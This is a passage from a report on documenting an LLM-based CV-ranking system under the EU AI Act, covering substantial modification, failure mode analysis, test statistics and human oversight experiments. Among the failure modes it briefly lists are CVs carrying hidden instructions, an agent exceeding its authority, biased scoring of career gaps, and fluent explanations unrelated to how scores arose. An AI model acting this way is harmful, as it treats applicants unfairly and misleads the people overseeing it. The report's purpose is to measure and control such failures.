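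**A new score threshold.** Moving the threshold from 60 to 62 is not a substantial modification if the company planned and tested for a range that includes 62. If the change was unplanned, whether it is substantial depends on its effect. A threshold of 70 would exclude most career-changers, which directly affects accuracy for specific groups and could discriminate against them, so a new assessment seems necessary. The law does not specify where between these cases a change becomes substantial. A company could also reach 70 by adding one point a month, with each step too small to count as a substantial modification. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to one, but the Act does not require this.

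An employer might also change the threshold, using a settings page that the company provides. CERRE treats an almost identical case as ambiguous, because the risks can change even when the code and training data have not. If the manual gives a permitted range, an employer that stays within it is using the system as the provider intended, but one that goes outside it may have become a provider without noticing. To protect itself and the employer, the company should restrict the settings page to values it has tested.

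When the host replaces the model behind an alias, it changes the CV system, because the model is a component of that system. Article 3(23) has no exception for changes that another firm makes. If the new model scores second-language applicants differently enough to affect compliance, the plain wording seems to require a new conformity assessment, even if the company doesn't know about the change. CERRE discusses a similar case, in which the vendor itself swaps the underlying model and accuracy changes significantly. Its answer depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated the swap or whether the exemption for continued learning applies. That exemption fits the CV system poorly, because the system's model changes only when the host replaces it.

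The company also couldn't solve the problem by declaring in advance that the host may update the model at any time. Annex IV requires details and test reports, and the company can't test a model that the host hasn't released. It could instead call a fixed snapshot, test each successor on its own CVs, and switch only if the results stay within declared limits. It can't do this if it calls an alias, because the host then switches the model before the company can test the new one.

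It is also uncertain who would be responsible. Article 25 applies to any third party that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and read literally, that could include the host. Authorities seem unlikely to treat the host as the provider of every hiring tool that uses the alias because of one routine update, but the article does not expressly exclude this.

Marketing the system for dismissals is the clearest case for a new assessment. The company assessed the system for ranking outside applicants. Annex III lists recruitment and decisions on ending employment under separate points, and CERRE reads a move from one listed use to another as a substantial modification. If the company starts to market version 2.3 for choosing whom to dismiss, it therefore needs a new conformity assessment, even if it changes no software. Its old tests used applicants' CVs, so they do not measure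 how well the scores identify employees who do their jobs badly.

If the employer only uploads its employees' CVs and dismisses those who score below 60, it has plainly broken its duty to follow the instructions for use. It is less clear that it has also become a provider, because Article 3(23) requires "a change to an AI system" and the employer has changed only what it does with the scores. The separate rule on repurposing in Article 25 covers only systems that were *not* already high-risk. In practice, an employer would probably also add performance reviews or attendance records, which would change the system.

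### No prescribed proof of a match

The Act requires version information in several places, including Annex IV, but on its face it doesn't require technical proof that the running system matches the dossier. The declaration of conformity must contain an unambiguous reference that identifies the system, and a product name with a version number might be enough. Under Annex VI, a provider that assesses its own system must verify that the development process and the monitoring after release are consistent with the dossier. This check covers the provider's procedures but not the configuration an employer is using on a given day. None of these provisions requires a *hash* (a short code computed from a file, which in practice changes whenever the file does) or a signed record of what was running. An authority can still demand evidence in a particular case, since the provider has to demonstrate compliance,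 but the provider may have nothing suitable if it kept no such records at the time.

A date and a version number may not identify a single configuration. Providers often test an update by giving it to randomly chosen users and comparing the results with the current version's. If the company had tried out its new prompt on one CV in ten during March, it could tell which prompt gave the applicant 57 only from a log that recorded the prompt. CERRE notes that such a trial could count either as development work or as deployment of a modified system, which might then need a new conformity assessment. The Act's exemption for research and testing before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. Article 60 separately allows such tests for high-risk systems, but requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

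Official guidance has not yet closed these gaps. The draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 cover only whether a system is high-risk, and guidance on compliance duties is to follow, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). In June CERRE said guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation, and the Commission does not appear to have issued them by early December. CERRE wants them to list changes that do and don't qualify, as EU guidance on software in medical devices does, and to leave routine updates outside the regime. This would benefit companies that update their products often, and CERRE discloses that members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the series support or input. The lists would still help the CV company tell which changes count as substantial, but they would not explain how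 to prove which version is running.

A technical standard is a more likely source of such a rule. According to the European Parliament, the harmonised standards were still in development in October 2026, except the one on quality management. They include work on logging, where a requirement to identify the configuration behind each log entry would fit.

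## How engineering analysis records known failure modes

The official investigating the applicant's score of 57 would want to know whether the CV company already knew of a fault that could explain it. Annex IV allows the company to spread that information across several items of the dossier. Engineers in older industries record it in one place, using *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA). The US military set out FMEA as a procedure in 1949, and aircraft makers, car makers and hospitals still use it.

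### FMEA step by step

An FMEA team lists a system's components and works out how each could go wrong. The CV company might start with one *component*, its name filter. One *way of failing* is to leave a name in the CV. The *cause* might be that the company wrote the filter's rules for the Latin alphabet and the applicant wrote her name in Greek letters. The *effect* is that the model receives the name, and her score may reflect what the name suggests about her origins.

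The team then looks for a *means of detection*, such as having an employee read fifty filtered CVs a week to check for leftover names. A *control* prevents the failure or limits the damage. For example, the software might hold back every CV that contains Greek letters until someone has removed the name by hand. The *remaining risk* is whatever the control misses, such as a Greek name spelled in Latin letters inside an email address. An entry that said only "filter may fail" would not give the team enough information to choose a control.

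Most teams also score each failure. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual procedure. The team rates each failure from 1 to 10 on the severity of its effect, the likelihood of its cause and the chance of detecting it. It then multiplies the three scores to get the *risk priority number* (RPN) and deals with the failures with the highest RPNs first.

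An auditor should check which way the detection scale runs. Rismani and colleagues describe a scale on which 10 means detection is most likely, whereas *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, which applies FMEA to remote examinations, uses 10 to mean detection is almost impossible. Only the second scale makes sense if a high RPN is supposed to mean high risk.

### An AI version

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt the method to AI. They look for failures that start in data, models, tools and operating environments, human and organisational processes, hostile conditions, and governance. In the CV system, the index could contain an outdated hiring criterion, the model could react to irrelevant wording, the host could time out, a recruiter could accept every score, a CV could contain hidden instructions, and the company could require no approval for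 a new prompt. AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, can also fail when planning or acting, and groups of agents can fail when communicating.

Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels. A technical component can fail, as when a model makes a wrong prediction. The operating loop can fail, for example by skipping a check or escalating a problem too late. An agent can exceed its authority. The network of agents or its governance can also fail, for instance when one agent's error spreads to the rest. A serious incident may involve all four levels.

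Their summary table lists twelve failure modes with typical causes, warning signals and controls. Several hardly concern a CV ranker, which has no long-term memory and takes no actions of its own. Brittleness, where a small change in the input produces a large change in the output, is relevant. Chen and Xiao (2026) found it in CV screening in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They wrote candidate profiles at set levels of competence, presented each in several ways, and discarded any version that changed the evidence of competence. Across six setups with open language models, the ability to identify stronger candidates did not ensure stable decisions when only the presentation changed. Version 2.3 could therefore still be brittle even if it agrees well with recruiters on average.

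Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity if it occurs, and their table has no risk priority number (RPN). They say that evidence must come from the exact configuration in use, and that engineers must document any change to a prompt, model or workflow and retest the affected parts. Their table is a good starting list, but a dossier also needs to show who suffers from each failure, how often it happened in tests and who is responsible for it. Their perspective paper does not test whether teams find more failures this way.

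### One complete record

The record below, with invented figures, covers one failure in version 2.3. The company found it in December 2027, a month before release.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | The hosted model with the company's system prompt |
| Failure mode | Scores a qualified applicant below 60 because of a career gap |
| Trigger | At least 12 months between the end of one job and the start of the next |
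| Affected group | People who took parental leave, were ill or were in prison; probably more women than men |
| Cause | Unconfirmed; the model may treat a gap as a sign of poor performance |
| Effect | The applicant misses the shortlist, and a recruiter may never read the CV |
| Measured rate | In 24 of 400 pairs (6%; 95% interval roughly 4% to 9%), only the CV without a gap reached 60. In 4 pairs, only the CV with the gap did |
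| Test set | 400 matched pairs for 20 jobs; every CV meets all the stated requirements; 20 runs per CV, using the median score |
| Configuration tested | Version 2.3 on 6 December 2027: dated model snapshot; hashes of the prompt, index and filter; threshold 60; temperature 0; host's serving software unknown |
| Detection signal | Monthly comparison of shortlisting rates for applicants with and without gaps; alert at a difference of 3 percentage points |
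| Control | The manual tells recruiters to read any CV with a gap that scores 50 to 59 |
| Remaining risk | Of the 24 CVs, 5 scored below 50, so the control would miss them; nobody has measured how many recruiters follow the instruction |
| Owner | Head of ranking, by name |
| Status | Open; automatic review list planned for version 2.4; retest after any change to the configuration |

The record defines the trigger, a career gap, by the number of months between one job and the next. This definition comes from *Quantifying the Impact of Human Capital, Job History, and Language Factors* (2021), a large analysis of CVs that mentions maternity leave, medical problems and imprisonment as common causes of gaps. Unless the record states a number of months, two engineers testing for "career gaps" could measure different things.

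A wrong score is harder to define because nobody knows the correct one. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, note that auditors lack large collections of CVs that have a known true ranking and that models have not seen in training. Matched pairs avoid this difficulty because the company only has to decide that a gap in a CV should not by itself keep a qualified person off the shortlist, not who would do the job best. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring models, starts from the similar principle that a model should at least shortlist a CV with every required qualification.

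That decision belongs in the dossier because people could dispute it. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in workplace questions, found no published research that directly established whether people with gaps in their CVs perform as well once hired. It also put the question to ten models, and all ten favoured the position that they do. These answers would be poor evidence for the CV company to rely on, since a model can endorse applicants with gaps when asked and still give their CVs lower scores.

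If the company created the gap by deleting a job, the second CV would also show less experience. Moving the earlier jobs back by a year or more instead would keep the total experience the same but make the applicant look slightly older. The 4 pairs with the opposite result are worth recording because they give some idea of how often small differences move a CV across the threshold in either direction.

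Repeated runs matter because a hosted model can give different scores to the same CV even at temperature 0. *Can AI Judge You?* scored each of 210 CVs 20 times on each of four models, 16,800 evaluations in all. The CV company also uses 20 runs, but the median can hide how often a CV fails. If a CV reaches 60 in 11 of the 20 runs, its median passes, but a real applicant gets only one run and would have a 45% chance of rejection. The company should therefore keep the individual scores. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, found a similar problem in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported failures on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't work out the failure rate per response, which is what users experience.

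The record can also go out of date. When the company rewrote its prompt in July 2028, the 6% became a measurement of an earlier configuration, so the status should have changed to "not verified for the current configuration" until someone reran the 400 pairs.

### The trouble with risk priority numbers

Suppose the company gave this failure 8 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 7 for detection before it introduced the monthly comparison. On the scale in *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, these scores mean an extreme effect, a slight chance of occurring and a slight chance of detection. The RPN is 8 × 4 × 7 = 224. The monthly comparison raises the chance of detection to "high", which scores 3, and the RPN falls to 8 × 4 × 3 = 96.

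The number has dropped from 224 to 96, but the model still rejects just as many applicants. Some employers have also filled their vacancies by the time the comparison is available. Better detection can lead to a correction, but a manager who saw only the lower number might think the correction had already been made.

The multiplication itself is unsound because the scores are ranks, as Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*. An 8 is worse than a 4 without being twice as bad. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as an RPN, and very different failures can have the same RPN. Severity, occurrence and detection scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, and so do scores of 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point of severity raises the first total by 64 and the second by 24. In the CV system, a display fault that misaligns the score column might get 3 for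 severity, 8 for occurrence and 4 for detection, which would give it an RPN of 96, the same as the career-gap failure.

The scores used in the calculation may also be poor guesses. Shebl and colleagues compared the scores of two hospital teams, which had analysed the use of two antibiotics, with three years of incident reports. The teams mostly gave severity scores of 5 to 7, while staff who reported similar incidents recorded no harm or minor harm. The comparison covered only 13 incidents, and hospital staff don't report every mistake, so the teams' scores may have been more accurate than the reports suggest. Still, neither set of figures would be a safe basis for ranking.

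A 2019 carmakers' handbook replaced the RPN with an "action priority" that teams look up from the three scores. The CV company could more simply keep the scores separate, deal with the most severe failures first and use a measured rate wherever it has one. The formula from Pan and colleagues is sounder than the RPN because it starts with a real probability, but it works only if severity has a meaningful unit, such as the number of qualified people who miss a shortlist.

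### What "none observed" supports

Many entries will have no measured failures. Suppose the company tests 300 CVs for a different fault, such as mixing up two applicants' work histories, and finds no cases. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts this upper limit at roughly 3/*n* after *n* tests without an event.

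The company multiplies the rate by the number of applications to estimate how many people could be affected, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does for failures of deployed models. With 20,000 applications, a rate of 1% gives an upper limit of 200 cases, though the true number could be zero. A stricter auditor could ask for more confidence, and the formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* works for any confidence level. At 99% confidence, the limit after 300 clean tests is about 1.5%, or about 300 cases.

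Clean results are much better evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur considers a test of 520 items in which none fails. The odds that the true failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% then fall by about 93%, while the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by less than 25%. To put an upper limit of 0.1% on the rate, which would still mean 20 people in 20,000, the company would need almost 3,000 clean tests.

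All these figures assume independent tests. If the company wrote 30 CVs and made ten versions of each, results for versions of the same CV would tend to be similar. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of versions per CV and ρ measures how similar their results are. With ten versions and a ρ of 0.1, the 300 tests are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the limit rises to nearly 2%, or about 380 cases. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends statistical models that include the dependence directly. Running 15 CVs 20 times each would also produce 300 scores, but they would provide very little information about applicants unlike those 15.

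The tests must also represent the people who use the system. If all 300 CVs describe software engineers writing in English, the result sets no upper limit on the failure rate for nurses writing in Polish. Even a representative sample may include few people from the group that matters. If 30 of the 300 CVs have a career gap and none fails, the failure rate for applicants with gaps could still be as high as 9.5%.

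An entry that reads "none observed" should give the number of tests, how the company chose them, how it checked for the failure and the resulting upper limit on the failure rate. Kaur looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outputs and tests.

### The case against using FMEA for AI

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that FMEA is the wrong tool for AI. Her paper reached a preprint server only in June 2026, but she wrote it in March 2023 for the security firm Trail of Bits, so it is not a reply to Pan and colleagues.

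Her objection starts from FMEA's origins in hardware. Electronic parts fail at random, and engineers can measure how long they last on average. Software failures are systematic, meaning a design flaw causes the same failure whenever the right conditions occur. Counting these failures as engineers count hardware failures doesn't help anyone find the flaw. FMEA also examines components individually, whereas some of the worst failures come from how components work together. Machine learning makes both problems worse, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn.

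The career-gap record partly supports the first objection. Nothing in version 2.3 wears out. The 6% is the share of test CVs that met the conditions for failure, and an employer with different applicants could see 2% or 15%. A provider would mislead its customers if it reported 6% as the system's failure rate, the way a manufacturer reports the failure rate of a pump. But this is an argument against the occurrence score more than against keeping a record, which is still useful if it describes the conditions and the test set.

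The second objection is harder to answer. Pan and colleagues themselves give an example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed. Their version of FMEA includes people and governance partly for this reason, but a team that works through a list of components can still miss such a combination.

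Practitioners have raised similar doubts. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved assessing the ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewees liked FMEA's structure, but said that it gave too little weight to social context and that they could not be sure of listing every failure. Some also found it hard to divide a large model into functions. The interviewers had only just explained the method, so these first impressions are weaker evidence than experience of using it.

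A long list of failure modes may still be incomplete. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy, notes that published analyses of radiosurgery identified from 86 to 409 failure modes.

### Analysing the whole system

Khlaaf proposes first defining the conditions in which the system should work, known in the field of self-driving cars as an *operational design domain*. For the CV system, this would cover job types, languages, recruiters and applicants. Assessors then go through combinations of categories, including the people involved, the part of the system and legally protected characteristics, and look for hazards in each. The combination of "applicant", "input data" and "pregnancy and maternity" could lead assessors to identify career gaps as a hazard before anyone had tested for it.

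Khlaaf rates each hazard with a number for severity and a letter for frequency. The career-gap failure would probably be a 2C, meaning "critical" because it causes serious errors for many people, and "occasional" because its rate is between 0.1% and 10%. The code shows both judgements, but she leaves the problem of estimating the frequency to future research.

The best-known alternative is *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which treats safety as a matter of control and feedback. It has four steps, and the CV company could apply them as follows:

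1. **Losses.** The team decides what it wants to prevent. Here, a qualified applicant loses a fair chance of a job.
2. **Control structure.** It draws who controls what and what information comes back. The company sets the prompt and threshold, and the recruiter decides whom to interview. The recruiter sees how the shortlisted applicants perform but learns nothing more about the rest.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** It looks for actions that could cause the loss. The recruiter might fill the vacancy without reading any CV that scored below 60.
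4. **Loss scenarios.** It works out why that could happen. The recruiter may believe that the threshold removes only unqualified people, and nothing in the process would correct that belief.

In this scenario the filter, index and threshold all work as designed, so a search for broken components would probably miss the failure. The analysis also suggests a different remedy, showing recruiters a random sample of rejected CVs.

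Rismani, Dobbe and Moon adapted STPA to AI in *From Silos to Systems* (2024) through three case studies: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin system and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the basic steps carried over but needed changes. For example, a warning system that nominally advises doctors becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to follow it. They also added losses that arise when retraining, updates or wider use outpace the existing safeguards. Switching the model behind an alias, as a host may do, is one such update. The case studies show that the method can be used on AI, but they do not show that it finds more failures than FMEA would on the same system.

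*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive, dependent on experts and mainly used where lives are at stake, as in aviation. Language models could do some of the work, but they introduce new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI-assisted safety tools and found, among other hazards, that such a tool could attribute two documents to different model versions without anyone noticing. A dossier written with such a tool could therefore contain mismatched versions before the product changes.

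A small company can combine methods. It can use a short STPA to look for hazards across the whole system, then write a record like the one above for each failure it finds. Khlaaf herself accepts FMEA for hardware components within a wider assessment.

### Known failures, foreseeable failures and open questions

The failure list should separate failures the company has observed from those it only expects. A failure is *known* if someone has seen it in a test or in use, as with career gaps. It is *foreseeable* if the design gives good reason to expect it but nobody has observed it. For instance, if an employer left last year's hiring criteria in the index, the software would rank applicants by the wrong standard. The FDA's list of unresolved anomalies does not cover failures like this.

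An *open unknown* is a question the company can't yet answer. For example, it may never have tested CVs longer than ten pages, or may not know why the model marks down career gaps. The company can't list failures nobody has imagined, but it can state which jobs, languages and CV formats its tests covered, so that an auditor can see what the tests left out. Without these labels, an auditor could mistake an untested worry for a measured fault, or assume that long CVs cause no trouble because the documentation doesn't mention them.

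### How incidents enter the record

Entries should move between these groups as evidence arrives, much of it after release. In the antibiotic study by Shebl and colleagues, the hospital teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of 22 reported incidents. Seven of the other nine involved omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. Comparing the teams' lists with the incident database would have shown the gap.

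Reliability engineers track failures through a *failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system*, or FRACAS. Someone reports an incident, an engineer finds the cause and corrects it, and the team checks whether the correction worked. Pan and colleagues recommend recording the model version, data and tools with each incident so engineers can compare failure rates before and after a change.

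They also warn against counting incidents without measuring use. In California's records of self-driving tests from December 2017 to November 2019, Waymo had 224 disengagements, in which a car left autonomous mode, and Zoox had 58. But Waymo drove much further, so its rate per mile was about one-seventh of Zoox's. Similarly, ten complaints from an employer with 20,000 applicants indicate a lower rate than five from an employer with 500. Complaints about hiring software will also miss many failures, because most rejected applicants never learn their score.

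Suppose the applicant who complained in December 2028 had taken two years off after having a child. If the company saved the old prompt and the host still offers the snapshot, it can rerun her CV on the March configuration, then run a version without the gap. If the score rises from 57 to 63 and stays there over repeated runs, her complaint belongs under the existing entry in the record.

The investigation might also show why the monthly comparison missed her. Her CV gave only the years of each job, and the company's script left her out because it also needs the months to calculate a gap. This is a new failure mode in the detection signal, so the score of 3 for detection was too optimistic. The company should count how many other CVs the script skipped, expand the test set with pairs that give only years, and run the whole set on the current configuration, since July's prompt may have made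 the failure better or worse.

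## How to document human oversight, and what experiments show

In the career-gap record, human review is meant to limit the damage. Recruiters are supposed to read any CV that has a career gap and scores 50 to 59, but nobody has measured how many do. Annex IV of the AI Act requires the provider to assess and describe oversight measures like this one, and Article 14 sets out what such measures must make possible.

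### What overseers must be able to do

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint the full text of Article 14. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

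- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

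CV scores are easy to misinterpret. They vary between runs, so 58 and 61 may mean the same thing. In their checklist, Punzi and colleagues ask how the provider tells recruiters when two scores are too close to separate. They also warn that explanations written by another firm's language model may be unreliable. If the CV company asks the hosted model to explain each score, the recruiter may read a fluent explanation that has little to do with how the model produced the score.

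The dossier should also name who reopens past decisions when the system is stopped. If an employer halts the ranking on Thursday because the name filter has failed, applicants whom the system rejected on Monday stay rejected unless someone reopens their files.

The Act requires the provider to *enable* all this, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the provider has succeeded. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), which models liability for AI oversight, calls Article 14 a capability standard. A regulator can observe that an employer appointed an overseer and held a training session, but not whether that person would recognise a bad score. Bauer adds that this ability fades when the system works well. He has a commercial interest in the problem because he runs a compliance consultancy. Still, a recruiter who has agreed with 200 scores in a row probably does look less closely at the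 next one.

### Who supplies each measure

The provider can build an oversight measure into the system, identify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The CV company can build an override button, a list of CVs for review and a log. Only the employer can choose the recruiter, give her enough time and make sure that overruling the software doesn't count against her, but the company still has to identify these measures before release.

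Punzi and colleagues ask whether the measures left to the deployer are feasible, and how the provider knows. For example, an employer with thousands of rejected CVs would probably ignore an instruction to have recruiters reread every one, however strict it looked in the manual, because it bought the software to avoid that work.

Incentives also affect whether overseers override a system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for real oversight, including that overseers know they may override the system, that their training covers cases where it is known to be wrong, and that overriding it doesn't hurt their careers. If an employer pays recruiters a bonus for filling vacancies quickly, the time each override takes counts against them. The system's provider can't forbid such a bonus, but it can warn against it in the manual and state in the dossier that its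 oversight plan assumes employers don't offer one.

Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, and it allows exceptions, for example in law enforcement. A recruitment system can comply with a single overseer.

### A template for describing oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written by 20 researchers in fields from computer science to law, contains the most detailed published form for documenting human oversight. The first part covers the task, the AI system and its known failure modes, the people who use it and the organisation around them. The second covers the goals of oversight, the tools that support it, the overseers' skills and authority, and the reporting lines. The third describes the four steps overseers take: monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene.

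Gaube and colleagues recommend documenting oversight separately for three layers. In *real-time* oversight, someone checks individual outputs and can correct them before they do harm. In *systemic* oversight, people look for patterns across many cases and change the system or the way it is used in response. In *compliance* oversight, they enforce laws and contracts. In the CV example, a recruiter rereads one application, an engineer compares shortlisting rates every month, and the employer's compliance officer can suspend the product.

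They also give five preconditions for success. Overseers must have the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly and be able to act, and a suitable action must be available in the circumstances. Version 2.3 fails the first precondition for most rejected applicants because the recruiter sees only the shortlist, and training her would not change that.

One of the four case studies imagines a hiring system that transcribes recorded video interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower an applicant's score. A warning tool therefore shows the hiring manager the sound quality and the rate of wrongly transcribed words. A technician watches for shifts between groups of applicants, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems are unfair. Filling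 in the form showed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

The hiring case is nevertheless too vague for a dossier. Overseers are to intervene according to their training and discretion, but the case gives no error rate at which the manager should ignore the score. It lists lack of time as a risk but not how many minutes the manager has. It also omits the template's entry for measurable results of oversight, such as fewer errors.

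The other three cases have details worth borrowing. In air traffic control, the oversight plan lets supervisors reduce a controller's workload by splitting a busy sector. In the head-scan case, a cluster of overrides is a signal for the systemic layer. With an automatic insulin system, the patient is the main overseer. He depends on alarms because the pump may adjust the dose while he sleeps, and if he doubts the glucose sensor, he can prick his finger and test the blood directly. Controllers and radiologists can also check the AI against separate evidence, using radar and the scan itself. A recruiter can do this only if she opens the CV.

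Members of the group wrote all four cases. The cases show that people with the right expertise can complete the form, but no employer or hospital has yet shown that completing it improves oversight.

### The fields a dossier needs

The company had planned an automatic review list for version 2.4. Suppose the list contains a random 25% of all rejected CVs, so that recruiters can also find failures nobody has anticipated. The record below describes this measure, again with invented figures.

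| Field | Entry | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees | One named recruiter per vacancy, with a deputy; the company's head of ranking reviews monthly totals | Employer; company |
| What they see | The job requirements and the full CV without the name; the score appears only after the recruiter has recorded a decision | Company |
| When they step in | Before the employer closes the shortlist; also after any alert from the monthly comparison | Both |
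| Time | At least 4 minutes per CV, and no more than 40 CVs a day | Employer |
| Authority | May add anyone to the shortlist without approval and may suspend ranking for the vacancy; overrides don't affect bonuses | Employer |
| Override log | Applicant number, score, configuration, the recruiter's decision before and after seeing the score, reason, time spent | Company |
| After a stop | Waiting CVs go to a recruiter; the employer reopens decisions made with the faulty configuration | Both |
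| Test of effectiveness | 50 CVs known to be wrongly rejected, mixed into the normal list over four weeks; recruiters corrected 30 (60%; 95% interval roughly 46% to 72%) | Both |
| Retest | After a change to the configuration, the review screen or the staff | Both |

The log records the recruiter's decision twice to show whether the score changed her mind. The list should also include some CVs that the software passed. Otherwise she knows that it rejected everyone on the list, and hiding the score achieves little. The company would have to test whether hiding the score helps at all.

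An override rate is hard to interpret without such a test. If recruiters reverse 2% of the software's rejections, the software may be accurate, or the recruiters may be approving its decisions without checking them.

### What a partial review leaves in place

Suppose 20,000 people apply and the system rejects 15,000 of them, including 200 who should have reached the shortlist. A random review of 25% of the rejections covers 3,750 CVs, including on average 50 of the 200 wrongful rejections. If recruiters correct 60% of those 50, 30 people reach the shortlist and the other 170 stay rejected.

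The company could truthfully write "a human reviews decisions" in its dossier, although the review corrects only 15% of the wrongful rejections. The general formula is

remaining errors = errors × (1 − share reviewed × share corrected),

which here is 200 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.60) = 170.

The formula also shows that reviewing half the rejected CVs, instead of a quarter, would help more than better training. With the correction rate still at 60%, it would leave 140 errors. Training that raised the rate to 90% would leave 155, and even perfect recruiters would leave 150 if they saw only a quarter of the CVs.

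At four minutes each, however, reviewing 3,750 CVs takes 250 hours, or more than eight hours for each wrong rejection corrected. A targeted review could do better. In the career-gap test, 19 of the 24 wrongly rejected CVs scored between 50 and 59. If the 200 errors followed the same pattern, reviewing every CV in that range would reach about 158 of them and correct about 95, leaving 105 uncorrected. But this review would miss an excellent applicant who scored 20 because the software had mixed up two work histories.

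A small random sample is therefore worth keeping, and it also lets the company estimate the total number of errors. If recruiters review a quarter of the CVs and correct 30 wrongful rejections, and they catch 60% of such errors, the estimated total is 30 ÷ (0.25 × 0.60) = 200. Multiplying 30 by four gives only 120 because it leaves out the errors that recruiters miss.

Recruiters can also make new mistakes. If they wrongly reverse 2% of the 3,700 correct rejections they review, they add 74 unqualified people to the shortlists, more than twice the number of qualified people they rescue. An employer might accept this because an unnecessary interview does less harm than a wrongful rejection, but the dossier should give both numbers.

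### Experiments on overseers

The 60% in this example is invented. Published experiments mostly measure something slightly different, which is how far an AI's advice changes people's choices.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report a large experiment run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants did sums for five minutes and then decided how much of the return on an investment to pay back to a lender. The researchers trained AI models to predict these results. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

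In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers told those using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women. That preference disappeared when they had advice from the fair models. When the advice came from the generic models, which strongly favoured men, it led the professionals to discriminate against women and made them less likely to choose Italians. The fair models did not reduce bias by nationality.

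The professionals were no more likely to follow a fair model than a generic one, and they didn't follow either closely. When the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice, so on the whole their overrides did not improve their choices. An auditor who saw only the override log might have thought these people were vigilant, but the AI's bias still affected whom they chose.

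EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. It recommends clear guidance on when to override the AI, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data for decision-makers on their own performance and possible biases.

A US experiment found that people followed the AI much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 participants to choose three of five candidates for interview, with four minutes for each decision. The 16 jobs ranged from computer systems analyst to housekeeper (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). The candidates being compared were equally qualified men whose names and membership of student and cultural groups indicated their race. Each participant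 made decisions without AI, with neutral recommendations, and with moderately and severely biased ones. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of real language models. For example, the moderately biased recommendations for high-status jobs favoured white candidates over Black ones 83.5% of the time.

People chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, people favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, people's choices matched the AI's bias when it was moderate, and were only slightly less biased than the recommendations when it was severe.

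Previous experience of hiring or using AI made no difference. In some conditions, people followed the bias even when they thought the recommendations were poor. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. Taking the test first increased the selection of candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for a job by up to 13%.

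The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the gap in compliance. Wilson and colleagues made the candidates equally good, so participants had little reason to reject the AI's suggestion. The European professionals were paid for choosing well and saw applicants who differed in education, income and other respects.

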